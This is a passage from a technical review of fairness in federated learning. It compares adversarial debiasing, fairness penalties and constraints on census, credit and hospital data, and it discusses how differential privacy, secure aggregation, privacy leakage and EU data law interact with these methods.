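Few studies compare a federated adversary with a fairness penalty on the same data split. The LG-FedAvg, FADE and FairVFL experiments include no penalty baseline. RESFL's baselines include PUFFLE, which uses a fairness penalty but also adds privacy noise. PUFFLE's detection score was only 41.9%, and there is no way to tell how much of its 29.8-point opportunity gap came from the noise.

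*Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, a 2026 paper on vertical federated learning, makes a more direct comparison. The protected attribute is age for credit decisions, sex for heart disease and race for violent reoffending. The baselines include the server's adversary and a penalty on how much the prediction changes when the server switches its noisy summary of the person's protected attribute.

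The outcome measure is the flip rate, the share of people whose decision changes when a generator edits their features to resemble those of the other group. The table gives averages over 30 runs, in per cent.

| Data and split | Accuracy, adversary | Flip rate, adversary | Accuracy, penalty | Flip rate, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, even | 71.8 | 1.0 | 73.5 | 0.7 |
| Credit, uneven | 72.0 | 8.2 | 73.0 | 6.9 |
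| Heart disease, even | 97.1 | 12.6 | 88.4 | 9.1 |
| Heart disease, uneven | 85.4 | 15.2 | 81.5 | 7.9 |
| Reoffending, even | 97.1 | 0.7 | 97.1 | 0.6 |
| Reoffending, uneven | 97.6 | 0.6 | 97.6 | 0.3 |

The penalty had a lower flip rate than the adversary in all six tests. It was also slightly more accurate on the credit data, but the adversary was four to nine points more accurate on the heart data.

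The flip rate favours the penalty because the penalty directly discourages changes in the prediction, while adversarial debiasing is only meant to hide the group. The flip rate is also a poor measure of gaps between groups. If the generator doesn't change a feature, a model can use that feature to reject many more women than men without any decision flipping. Demographic parity and equalised odds could therefore rank the two methods differently.

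On the credit data, the adversary hid age no better than methods that did not try to hide it. A new attacker trained on the frozen representations could tell whether someone was above or below 25 with a balanced accuracy of about 62%, whichever baseline had produced them.

The paper's own method, SCC-VFL, gives the adversary a smaller role. It sorts each party's features into those the protected attribute should not affect, those that may legitimately change with it, and proxies that could reveal it. A generator then edits only the features that may change, and the server penalises any resulting change in the prediction. The adversary tries to recover the attribute from the proxies and the unaffected features, and the parties train their encoders and generators to prevent this.

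SCC-VFL had a flip rate of 2.1% on the evenly split heart data and at most 0.12% in the other five tests. Low flip rates are expected, since it trains on edits of this kind. Its accuracy was usually close to the baselines' and was higher on the heart data. The attacker's accuracy on the credit data fell only to 57.9%, so the representations still contained some information about age.

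## Data divided along real boundaries: states and hospitals

Unlike random splits, real boundaries between clients change several things at once, including the mix of groups, how common the outcome is and how staff record it. Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, describe patients at four trusts (groups of hospitals) in the UK's National Health Service between December 2019 and March 2021:

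| | Oxford | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 22,857 | 37,896 | 10,293 | 1,177 |
| Had COVID-19 | 8.8% | 5.3% | 4.3% | 12.2% |
| South Asian | 1.9% | 0.4% | 13.2% | 6.0% |
| Ethnicity not stated | 18.1% | 22.1% | 10.3% | under 1% |

The records cover different months at each trust, which probably explains some of the variation in COVID-19 rates. The last row matters for any fairness method because a penalty or adversary that treats "not stated" as a group would compare different kinds of people at each trust. Hospitals may also use different brands of blood analyser, so a difference in readings may not reflect a difference in patients. Tests on such data are closer to real use, but they rarely show which of these differences caused a result.

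### Fifty-one clients from the US census

Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, used US census records, with one client for each of the 50 states and one for Puerto Rico. Each client had 1,000 people for training and 2,000 for testing, so Wyoming had the same weight as California. Chang and Shokri trained small neural networks to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has public health insurance or has a job. They trained the networks at each client alone, on the pooled records, and by federated averaging with every client in every round. None of these runs included a fairness method.

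The equalised odds gap below is the largest difference between any two groups in either the true or the false positive rate. Chang and Shokri measured it on each client's own test data and averaged it over the clients. Gaps are in percentage points, and ± shows the spread over five runs.

| Task and attribute | Gap, alone | Gap, pooled | Gap, federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 14.6 ± 0.7 | 17.7 ± 3.0 | 19.8 ± 0.7 |
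| Income, race | 50.6 ± 2.6 | 47.8 ± 1.3 | 51.4 ± 2.1 |
| Health insurance, sex | 4.2 ± 0.3 | 3.4 ± 0.2 | 2.9 ± 0.5 |
| Health insurance, race | 22.6 ± 1.3 | 17.0 ± 2.1 | 16.1 ± 2.1 |
| Employment, sex | 9.2 ± 0.4 | 5.9 ± 0.5 | 5.9 ± 0.3 |
| Employment, race | 37.4 ± 2.3 | 24.3 ± 1.0 | 23.7 ± 0.3 |

Federated training raised accuracy on all three tasks, by 2.6 to 6.4 points over local training. On health insurance and employment, it also narrowed every fairness gap about as much as pooling the data did. On income, it did not improve fairness, and the gap between the sexes grew by five points.

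Chang and Shokri conclude that federated training adds bias beyond what a model would learn from the pooled data. The census results support this only weakly. The federated gap was clearly wider than the pooled one only on income, and for sex the 2.1-point difference is smaller than the spread of the pooled runs. Pooling also widened that gap compared with training alone, so averaging the clients' models cannot be the whole cause.

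Group shares varied more between states in the income data than in the other two datasets, which fits the theory that uneven group mixes cause fairness problems. However, Chang and Shokri also split the CelebA photographs evenly and at random between clients, and trained models to predict age. The gap between the sexes was 21.9 points when clients trained alone, 22.2 when their data was pooled and 26.4 with federated training, so federated training can widen a gap even when clients have similar data.

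The gaps by race are partly an effect of small samples. Some of the nine racial categories had very few people in some states. In a group with ten high earners, the true positive rate has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, and taking the largest difference among nine groups picks out the most extreme errors.

When predicting income, four other federated algorithms had nearly the same gap between the sexes as federated averaging. A fifth, Scaffold, which corrects for differences between clients' gradients, had a gap of only 9.9 points. But its accuracy was 69.5%, lower than models trained alone, so this was not a useful improvement.

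### How bias spreads between states

On the income task, federated training narrowed the gap most in states whose own models had the widest gaps, and tended to widen it in states whose gaps were narrow. Chang and Shokri take this as a sign that bias spreads. But all the states receive the same model, so the pattern would arise even if bias did not spread. If one state's own model had a gap of 25 points, another's had 5, and the shared model had 15 in both states, the first state's gap would shrink by 10 points and the second's would grow by 10, whatever had caused the shared model's gap.

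Their other test is more convincing. In each round, they left one state's update out of the average and measured how the gap changed in the other states. The gap elsewhere tended to narrow when they left out a state with a wide gap and to widen when they left out one with a narrow gap. They added up these one-round effects rather than retraining the model without the state, so the test does not show what would happen if that state left the federation.

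The networks received each person's sex as an input. During local training, the state with the widest gap increased the weights that connect this input to the first layer, and the state with the narrowest gap reduced them. Averaging then passed part of the increase on to every other state. These weights are only 104 of the model's 1,792 parameters. To see how much they mattered, Chang and Shokri multiplied them by a constant in the finished model:

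| Multiplier | Equalised odds gap | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 77.9% |
| 1 (unchanged) | 19.8 | 21.7 | 78.5% |
| 10 | 96 | 78 | 67% |

Rescaling the other first-layer weights barely changed the gap. Most of the gap between the sexes therefore came from the model's direct use of sex, which a developer could prevent by leaving sex out of the inputs. Chang and Shokri point out that a model may still be biased through features correlated with the attribute, as postcode often is with race. They did not study which parameters would cause the bias in that case, and there may be no small set of them to rescale.

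Chang and Shokri tested only one fairness method, reweighting, which is neither a penalty nor an adversary. Reweighting by sex within each state reduced the equalised odds gap between the sexes from 19.8 to 4.5 points and accuracy from 78.5% to 78.1%. Using weights calculated from all the states' totals reduced the gap to 4.4 points. Local debiasing was therefore enough here, probably because every state had plenty of men and women and because the gap was measured within each state and then averaged. They did not report how reweighting changed the gap across all states combined.

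The racial gap was harder to close, and reweighting by race within each state reduced it only from 51.4 to 36.7 points. Reweighting by one attribute did not reduce the gap for the other. The racial gap stayed at about 52 points when the weights were based on sex, and the gap between the sexes stayed at about 20 points when they were based on race.

### Personalised models at 42 hospitals

Chang and Shokri suggest that clients could limit the spread of bias by keeping models of their own instead of overwriting them with the shared one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Impact of Personalization on Fairness in Federated Learning for Healthcare*, tested this on eICU, a database of intensive care stays at US hospitals. (They are a different team from the designers of FedGFT.) They used a method called Ditto, in which hospital k trains a personal model θₖ alongside the shared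 model w by minimising

Lₖ(θₖ) + (λ/2) ‖θₖ − w‖²

where Lₖ is the prediction loss on the hospital's own patients. With λ at zero, the hospital trains alone. The larger λ is, the closer the personal model stays to the shared one. The formula contains no fairness term, and no run in the study used a debiasing method.

The models used data from a patient's first 24 or 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The table shows the average equalised odds gap across 42 hospitals, in percentage points.

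| Prediction after | Attribute | Alone | Federated averaging | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Race | 69.4 | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| 24 hours | Sex | 18.9 | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| 24 hours | Age (over 63 or not) | 26.7 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| 48 hours | Race | 50.1 | 12.4 | 16.9 |
| 48 hours | Sex | 19.8 | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| 48 hours | Age (over 63 or not) | 23.4 | 11.7 | 14.0 |

Ordinary federated averaging substantially reduced every fairness gap, in contrast to the income results. For the 24-hour predictions, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in fairness between the personalised and shared models. Personalisation tended to improve fairness at hospitals with wide gaps and worsen it at those with narrow ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that a personalised model takes on some of the bias of the model the hospital would have trained alone.

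In *Enhancing Group Fairness in Federated Learning through Personalization*, Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024) report that personalisation can improve local fairness as an unintended benefit. They considered several methods, including clustering similar clients and fine-tuning the shared model locally, and the effect may depend on the method and the data.

The large gaps by race should be interpreted with caution. The study included only hospitals with more than 100 deaths and put 15% of each hospital's records in the test set, so the smallest hospitals had around 15 test-set deaths across all racial groups. If a group has only one death in the test set, its true positive rate is either 0% or 100%. The gaps also depend on the cut-off for predicting death, because a model that predicts few deaths in any group can have small gaps.

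Federated training does not always help with hospital data. Chang and Shokri also trained models to diagnose skin lesions from images at four medical centres, again without debiasing. Compared with training alone, federated averaging widened the accuracy gap between the sexes at all four centres, for example from 6 to 13 points at one. It also lowered accuracy at every centre, by 6 to 18 points, so the comparison is between working local models and a badly trained federated one. With 400 held-out images per centre, half from each sex, the accuracy gap would have a standard error of roughly 4 points, about as large as most of the changes in the gap.

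### Fairness limits at 11 hospitals

Cui and colleagues tested FCFL, their algorithm that limits the fairness gap at each client, on 11 hospitals in the eICU database. A logistic regression model predicted whether a patient would stay in intensive care for more than a week. The protected attribute was race, with two categories, and was not an input to the model. The table compares FCFL with AgnosticFair and with a plain penalty on every hospital's gap. The last column gives the demographic parity gap at the worst hospital, in points, with the spread over five random splits into training and test data.

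| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy at lowest hospital (%) | Gap at worst hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgnosticFair | 69.5 | 60.1 | 11.5 ± 1.2 |
| Penalty | 67.6 | 59.3 | 11.0 ± 4.5 |
| FCFL, limit of 10 points | 69.1 | 61.4 | 9.3 ± 1.4 |
| FCFL, limit of 5 points | 69.1 | 60.9 | 6.8 ± 1.1 |

FCFL met the looser limit on average but missed the stricter one, possibly because it enforces the limit on the training patients, using a smooth approximation of the model's yes-or-no decisions. FCFL still had a smaller gap than the penalty at slightly higher accuracy, but the penalty's results varied so much between splits that the size of this advantage is uncertain. AgnosticFair was at a disadvantage because it aims for fairness across the whole population rather than within each hospital.

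In another experiment, Cui and colleagues first trained a model without fairness limits, and its gap at the worst hospital was about 20 points. They then set each hospital's limit to a fraction of its original gap. With limits at one fifth of the original gaps, the largest gap fell to about 5 points, and accuracy at the lowest-scoring hospital fell from 62% to 60%. This is the most direct evidence that a fairness constraint can work across real hospitals, but it covers only one task and one attribute.

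### An adversary and four NHS trusts

The study of the four NHS trusts used an adversary but not federated training. Its results show how an adversary performs with real differences between hospitals, but not the effect of averaging adversaries across clients.

The task was to detect COVID-19 in emergency patients from blood tests and vital signs. As in Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's method for equalised odds, the adversary received the model's score and the true label, and tried to predict the patient's ethnicity. The main model minimised

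L_P + L_P/L_A − αL_A

where L_P is its own loss, L_A is the adversary's loss and α sets the strength of debiasing. The middle term is an addition to the usual formula. It is large while the adversary guesses well, which pushes the model to hide ethnicity early in training, and it fades as the adversary's loss grows.

Yang and colleagues trained the ethnicity models only on Oxford patients and tested them on later Oxford patients and on patients from the other three trusts. They measured fairness as the standard deviation of the true and false positive rates across ethnic groups, shown here in percentage points.

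| Trust | True positives, ordinary | True positives, adversary | False positives, ordinary | False positives, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 3.9 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Portsmouth | 4.9 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Birmingham | 9.9 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Bedfordshire | 9.6 | 9.5 | 10.4 | 9.7 |

The adversary almost halved the spread in true positive rates at Oxford, which supplied the training data, but reduced it by only 0.1 points at each of the other trusts. False positive rates improved most at Birmingham. Overall performance changed little. Some of the rates are very imprecise. Portsmouth, for example, had 42 Chinese patients, and at its average infection rate only about two of them would have had COVID-19.

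In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues tested fairness between sites by pooling the records of all four trusts and having the adversary predict the hospital group instead of ethnicity. When they mapped the COVID-19 cases by similarity, some Oxford cases formed a separate cluster, which they attribute to local equipment and recording practices. The adversary reduced the spread between trusts from 2.0 to 1.7 points for true positives and from 5.3 to 4.8 for false positives. Oxford supplied 74% of the training records and Bedfordshire 0.6%, and Yang and colleagues say such imbalance is a likely reason gaps remained.

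The same team tested an adversary again in Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, this time on the three trusts outside Oxford. Compared with an ordinary neural network, it reduced the spread across ethnic groups in four of six comparisons and increased it slightly in the other two. It also correctly cleared 2 to 4 percentage points fewer patients without COVID-19. At Bedfordshire, the adversary's spread in true positive rates was below 0.1 points, compared with 9.5 in the first study. Such a large change at a trust with about 140 COVID-19 cases suggests that neither figure is reliable. Results were also mixed for predicting discharge from intensive care, where the adversary widened the spread in true positive rates but narrowed it in false positive rates.

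### Fairness in healthcare studies and in use

*Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* (Mir, Abbas and Lee, 2026) reviewed 38 studies from 2020 to 2024 and reports that 32 (84%) address fairness, including those that discuss it without measuring it. The review selected studies for discussing ethical questions, so the share in healthcare federated learning as a whole is probably lower. Twenty-two studies considered fairness between patient groups and 19 considered fairness between institutions. *FairFedMed* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, makes the same distinction. Only four of the reviewed studies looked at combinations of attributes, such as race and sex.

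Adversarial debiasing was the most common method for reducing gaps between patient groups. Mir and colleagues say that methods of this kind reduced disparities by 30% to 70%, often with a 2% to 8% loss in accuracy. These ranges combine different measures and tasks, and the review accepted simulated federations as well as real ones, so they do not predict the results for a hospital network.

Five of the 38 studies (13%) had real-world validation. Elsewhere, the review describes the same 13% as clinical deployment, which is a stronger claim because a team can validate a model on real patients' records without using it in their care. None of the studies discussed here describes a deployed federated system that uses a fairness penalty or an adversary, though an organisation could be running one without publishing the results.

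More recent work has not filled this gap. *HIV-PrivFed* (Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues, 2026) used 13 European cities as natural clients for HIV screening, but studied fairness between cities, not demographic groups. *Enhancing segmentation fairness through curriculum learning and progressive loss*, a 2026 study of X-rays, compares federated methods for demographic fairness, but simulates its sites from a single dataset. Monitoring fairness after deployment is rare even outside federated learning. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, an October 2026 review of diagnostic AI, found that only 7 of 87 studies tracked fairness over time or after deployment.

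## Experiments with privacy protection: noise, group size and leakage

In federated learning, records stay with the clients, but the updates that clients send still carry information about those records. *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and others that rebuild training images almost exactly from a client's gradients. The usual defences are secure aggregation and differential privacy. Both affect how well fairness methods work, and fairness methods create new information that must be protected.

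### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server the sum of the clients' messages but not the individual messages. In a simple version, two clients agree on a secret random number. One adds it to its message and the other subtracts it from its own. If the messages are 40 and 25 and the secret number is 17, the server receives 57 and 8, which still add up to 65. The protocol can only compute sums, so a fairness method can use it only if the server needs only sums.

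Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from the result, even from a sum. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

for any set of outcomes O and any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 2, including a person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 7.4. The δ is a small allowance for exceptions to this limit. Some studies protect everything a person contributes and others protect a single record, so the same ε can mean different things.

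In federated training, each client first clips its gradient, scaling it down to a maximum length C if it is longer. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size. The clients then add up their gradients, and the protocol adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C. Without clipping, one person's contribution could be arbitrarily large, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it.

### Why noise harms small groups most

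Suppose a server wants to know what share of a group receives a positive prediction. One person can change the number of positive predictions by at most 1. A standard formula sets the standard deviation of the noise at √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, which is 4.8 people for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The noise does not depend on the size of the group, but its effect on the rate does:

| Group size | Error from privacy noise | Ordinary sampling error, for a rate of 50% |
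|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.7 points | 7.1 points |
| 5,000 | 0.10 points | 0.71 points |

The privacy error is 100 times larger in the small group, while the sampling error is only ten times larger. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (Xue and Yu, 2026) proves a similar result for a method that adjusts the cut-offs after training. When a single party holds N records, the demographic parity gap exceeds the chosen limit by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√N + 1/(Nε). The algorithm divides the noise in the gap by the size of the smaller group. With the same ε and δ, the noise has a standard deviation of 19 points if that group has 50 members. The theory assumes every group makes up at least a fixed share of the population, so it offers little reassurance about very rare groups.

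The error depends on where the noise is added and how many times the gap is measured. If the 5,000 people belong to 100 clients and each client adds its own noise, the error in the group's rate rises from 0.10 to about 1 point. Secure aggregation avoids this by letting the clients add the noise once, to the total. Training measures the gap repeatedly, and for a fixed total privacy budget, the noise in each measurement grows roughly with the square root of the number of measurements. With 100 measurements, the error for the group of 50 would be about as large as the whole range of possible rates.

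Clipping causes a separate harm. A model tends to fit the most common patterns first, so people from small groups often have larger gradients, which clipping shrinks the most.

### A fairness limit with private sums

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Granqvist and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Fairness in Private Federated Learning*, combine a fairness constraint with both protections. Their algorithm, FPFL, requires for every group a that

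| F/n − Fₐ/nₐ | ≤ α

where F/n is the overall rate of some outcome, such as missing a high earner, Fₐ/nₐ is the group's rate, and α is the tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because, for some fairness measures, a useful model cannot have both exact equality and differential privacy.

Let gₐ be the amount by which the gap exceeds α, or zero if it does not. Each iteration updates a multiplier λₐ for each group and then the model weights w:

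λₐ ← λₐ + γgₐ

w ← w − η [ ∇L + Σₐ (λₐ + c·gₐ) ∇gₐ ]

L is the average prediction loss, γ and η are step sizes, and c is the damping parameter. The multiplier builds up with past violations, while the damping term c·gₐ responds to the current one and shrinks as the gap closes. In the Adult experiment, γ was 0.01 and c was 2. If the gap exceeds the tolerance by 10 percentage points, the damping term is 0.2, while the multiplier rises by 0.001 per iteration and takes 200 iterations to reach the same size. The damping term also makes the loss surface curve upwards around the set of fair models, which helps training settle there.

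Each client sends the server a single vector containing the gradient of its loss and, for each group, its part of Fₐ, the gradient of that part and its number of members nₐ. The server adds up these vectors and uses the sum to calculate the rates, the gaps and their gradients. With two groups, the vector is about three times as long as an ordinary gradient.

FPFL needs an exchange for every step. Clients cannot reduce communication by taking several steps on their own, because on a phone with one owner the local gap is always zero and the constraint would have no effect.

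Clipping also affects the measured gap. It scales a client's Fₐ and nₐ by the same factor, which leaves the client's own rate unchanged. But clients with large gradients then count for less in the group's rate, so the estimate gives more weight to clients whose data the model already fits well.

### Results on census records

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues divided the Adult training records among about 16,000 simulated users, with an average of two records each. They set ε to 2 for each user's whole contribution and limited the gap in false negative rates to 2 percentage points. The equal opportunity gap compares these rates between groups, but they compared each group's rate with that of the whole population. On this test set, the gap measured their way is about 85% of the gap between men and women.

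The table shows results for a network with ten hidden units. Accuracy is in per cent and gaps are in percentage points.

| Protection | Users per round | Accuracy, no constraint | Gap, no constraint | Accuracy, constraint | Gap, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 85.1 | 12.1 | 85.5 | 3.6 |
| Clipping | 200 | 84.4 | 16.9 | 85.3 | 1.8 |
| Clipping and noise | 200 | 82.8 | 17.1 | 79.3 | 6.0 |
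| Clipping and noise | 1,000 | 84.7 | 14.8 | 85.1 | 0.1 |

Without the constraint, clipping caused nearly all of the increase in the gap, and noise mainly lowered accuracy. With 1,000 users per round, the constraint removed almost the entire gap without lowering accuracy. The exact figure of 0.1 is imprecise because the test set has only 590 high-earning women, so their false negative rate has a standard error of about 2 points.

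A network with three hidden layers was more fragile. With 200 users per round, noise and the constraint together reduced its accuracy to 28.1%, far below the 76% from predicting "low income" for everyone. The gap was only 3.6 points, so a small gap does not show that private training has worked. With 1,000 users per round, accuracy recovered to 84.8% and the gap was 2.7 points. The method needed damping here, since the gap without it was 16.7 points. On the smaller network, the method did nearly as well without damping, with a gap of 2.3 points.

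### Results on handwritten digits

The second test used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues kept only the digits, from 3,383 writers, and divided the writers into three artificial groups. They left the images from 45% of the writers in black ink and turned those from another 45% blue. They made the images from the remaining 10% look like chalk on a blackboard, then blurred and rotated them. The constraint limited the difference in accuracy between any group and the whole population to 4 points.

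| Protection | Population assumed for the noise | Users per round | Accuracy, no constraint | Gap, no constraint | Accuracy, constraint | Gap, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 96.0 | 13.4 | 95.0 | 4.7 |
| Clipping | – | 100 | 94.6 | 16.6 | 95.4 | 5.3 |
| Clipping and noise | 3,383 | 100 | 80.7 | 40.9 | 9.3 | 1.5 |
| Clipping and noise | 338,300 | 2,000 | 95.1 | 15.7 | 90.3 | 7.4 |
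| Clipping and noise | 3.4 million | 2,000 | 95.1 | 15.3 | 92.7 | 7.3 |

With the real number of writers, noise tripled the ordinary model's gap. Adding the constraint as well reduced accuracy to slightly below that of guessing among ten digits.

The constraint makes training more sensitive to noise, partly because its longer vector needs a higher clipping bound (350 instead of 250 in this test) and the noise grows with the bound. Each group's rate is also a ratio of two noisy numbers. If the noise reverses the sign of a gap, the next update widens the gap instead of narrowing it.

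The last two rows are hypothetical. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues calculated the noise as if the population were 100 or 1,000 times larger, without collecting more handwriting. A larger population needs less noise because each person is less likely to take part in any given round. Under that assumption, the constraint halved the gap but missed the 4-point limit and lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points. The method therefore looks plausible for a phone maker with hundreds of thousands of users, but not for a federation of a few thousand people.

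### A fair model and its private copy

Padala, Damle and Gujar (2021), in *Federated Learning Meets Fairness and Differential Privacy*, describe a different method that is also called FPFL. Each client trains a fair model on its own records, using a multiplier on its local gap. It then trains a second model, with clipping and noise, to imitate the first one's predictions, and sends only the second model to the server. The second model's training does not use the protected attribute.

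This arrangement keeps noise out of the fairness calculation, and the server receives no group counts. Each copy of the model is private before it leaves the client, so the method does not need secure aggregation. But the debiasing is entirely local, so it can miss a fairness gap across all clients and does not work on phones with one owner.

Padala and colleagues used only five clients for demographic parity and two for equalised odds, because high-earning women make up 3% of the Adult records. Without privacy protection, the fairness method reduced the demographic parity gap on Adult, measured between one group and everyone, from 17 points to 2.9, and accuracy fell from 87% to 85%. The private copies did about as well at ε = 10. Accuracy fell as ε decreased, but the gaps followed no consistent trend. They think that, for equalised odds, the clients had too few distinct records in each category.

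The researchers had also duplicated some records, especially those of the smaller group, to give every client the same number. The privacy guarantee covers one record, so a person whose record appears twice has an effective ε twice as large. The duplication therefore weakens protection especially for the smaller group, whose members were already the easiest to single out.

### Noise on the protected attribute

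*FedPF* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to the protected attribute instead of the model updates. Before training, each client randomly changes some people's recorded group. With two groups, a person's recorded group stays correct with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1. The clients then train on the noisy data with a fairness constraint, and the server updates the constraint's multipliers.

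Mixing the labels makes the groups look more alike than they are. If the groups are equally large, a true gap of 20 points appears to be 9 points at ε = 1 and only 1 point at ε = 0.1. The effect is stronger when one group is small. If 10% of people belong to the minority, only 23% of those labelled as minority members at ε = 1 really are, and the 20-point gap appears to be about 4 points. The server knows how often labels change, so it could correct for this on average, but that would also magnify random errors.

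Sun and colleagues tested FedPF with six small computers as clients. The table shows, in percentage points, FedPF's gap on Adult with age as the protected attribute and the smallest gap among four other methods.

| ε | Labels changed, two groups | Smallest gap among the others | FedPF's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.8% | 65.6 ± 19.2 | 71.1 ± 19.1 |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 66.7 ± 18.1 | 71.5 ± 2.9 |
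| 1 | 26.9% | 74.5 ± 8.1 | 69.0 ± 22.9 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 78.3 ± 21.6 | 39.6 ± 22.7 |
| 100 | 0% | 82.7 ± 17.6 | 36.8 ± 25.9 |

FedPF had the second-lowest bias at the two strictest privacy settings, although Sun and colleagues write that it had the lowest even under strict privacy. It had a large advantage only at ε = 10 and above, where almost every label is correct and the attribute has practically no protection. Their headline figure, a 42.9% reduction in the gap, comes from a test on banking data without privacy protection.

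They also report that, with a fairness limit in place, the model's loss first fell and then rose as they relaxed privacy, so an intermediate ε gave the best predictions. They suggest that moderate fairness limits prevent overfitting. This may be true, but training lasted only five rounds, and FedPF's accuracy on Adult varied by less than a percentage point across all values of ε.

### Private constraints on pooled data

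Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025), in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, found a more economical way to measure the gap. Their algorithm, RaCO-DP, protects each person's whole record. They tested it only on pooled data, where it repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random batch of people and add up the model's predicted probabilities by group and outcome. Two groups and two outcomes give a table of four numbers.
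2. Add noise to each number. Each person belongs to one group and has probabilities that add up to 1, so one person changes the table by at most 1 in total.
3. Calculate the groups' rates from the noisy table and raise the multipliers for any limits the model exceeds.
4. Calculate each person's gradient, using the noisy group totals in the fairness term. Clip the gradients, add them up, add noise and update the model.

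The table uses some of the privacy budget only once, and the algorithm can then reuse it freely because further calculations on a private result reveal nothing more. The table also solves a problem with clipping, because the fairness term depends on the whole batch, and the group totals let the algorithm split that term into one contribution per person.

On Adult and two other datasets, private logistic regression was sometimes nearly as accurate as the version without privacy. Yaghini and colleagues attribute this to training few parameters on many records with only a few dozen updates. A much larger network trained on the CelebA photographs with ε = 1 reached 90% accuracy with a demographic parity gap of 10 points, compared with 95% accuracy without privacy. Yaghini and colleagues conclude that the conflict between privacy and fairness may be smaller than researchers had believed.

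Small groups remain a problem in their theory. If the smallest group is 100 times smaller, the two main terms of the convergence bound grow by factors of about 5 and 3. Clipping can also prevent the model from meeting a strict limit. When Yaghini and colleagues required a false negative rate of zero on the Adult dataset, clipping bounds below 12.5 made the target unreachable even without noise.

The approach could suit federated learning, because clients could compute the table through secure aggregation. Each client would then send one gradient, whereas in Rodríguez-Gálvez's method it sends one for the loss and one for each group. A shorter vector might allow a lower clipping bound and therefore less noise. However, computing the table would add an exchange to each step, and Yaghini and colleagues did not test this federated version.

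### What fairness methods expose

Most methods for reducing the global gap need counts or scores by group. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026) points out that collecting these directly reveals the make-up of each institution's population and how the model treats it. If the data comes from a phone with one owner, the count reveals the owner's group.

Secure aggregation hides each client's counts, but others can sometimes deduce a client's contribution from the total. In FedGFT, the server sends back a multiplier based on the global gap. If the two lenders from the earlier example use it, bank 1 can work out that the gap is 0.32, subtract its own contribution of 0.48 and obtain bank 2's contribution of −0.16. This is harder with many clients, but the server can still compare the totals from two rounds that differ by one client. Noise prevents such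 deductions, with the trade-off calculated above. Secure aggregation also makes it harder to notice a client that reports false counts.

To use a penalty or an adversary, clients must also hold the protected attribute. A bank that has never recorded its applicants' ethnicity would have to start recording it or guess it. Those records could later leak or be used for another purpose. According to Chen and colleagues' survey, there is also a risk that a model that must perform equally well for a small group may memorise the few records it has from that group, which makes it easier to tell who was in the training data.

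The shared adversary in FADE could also leak information about clients' data, even though group labels never leave the clients. An attacker could create artificial records and adjust them until the adversary no longer distinguished them from the victim's group. These records will resemble the victim's data if the victim is the only client in that group, but will reveal only what members have in common if the group has many clients. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem on matching distributions implies such an attack is possible in general. They suggest adding noise while training the adversary, or letting clients opt out often, but they tested neither as a defence. Opting out would also weaken the debiasing.

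These risks weaken the claim that hiding an attribute from the representation protects privacy. Adversarial debiasing offers often incomplete protection against someone who sees only the representation or the predictions. It does not guarantee any limit on what the server can learn from clients' updates.

Differential privacy limits how much one person's participation affects what the model reveals, but it does not stop the model from learning general patterns. If shopping habits predict sex, an attacker can use them to guess the sex of someone who was never in the data. Protecting only the sensitive attribute, as FedPF does, is weaker still. Yaghini and colleagues note that attackers may identify people from their other features or infer the attribute from correlated ones. A system that needs both kinds of protection therefore has to combine methods and test them together.

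### EU law on using protected attributes

Padala and colleagues overstate the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) when they write that it prevents the collection of sensitive attributes. Article 9 prohibits processing "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but allows exceptions such as explicit consent. Sex and age, the attributes in their experiments, are not among these categories, although processing them still needs a legal basis.

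Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of data in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must also restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, record why the processing was necessary, and delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

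Keeping records at the clients fits the restriction on sharing, but the other conditions still apply. Group totals may also count as personal data if someone can link them to an individual, as when they come from a phone with a single owner. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and postponing the rules for high-risk ones. What the law permits at the end of 2026 therefore depends on how much of that proposal has taken effect by then.

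## Experiments with dishonest clients

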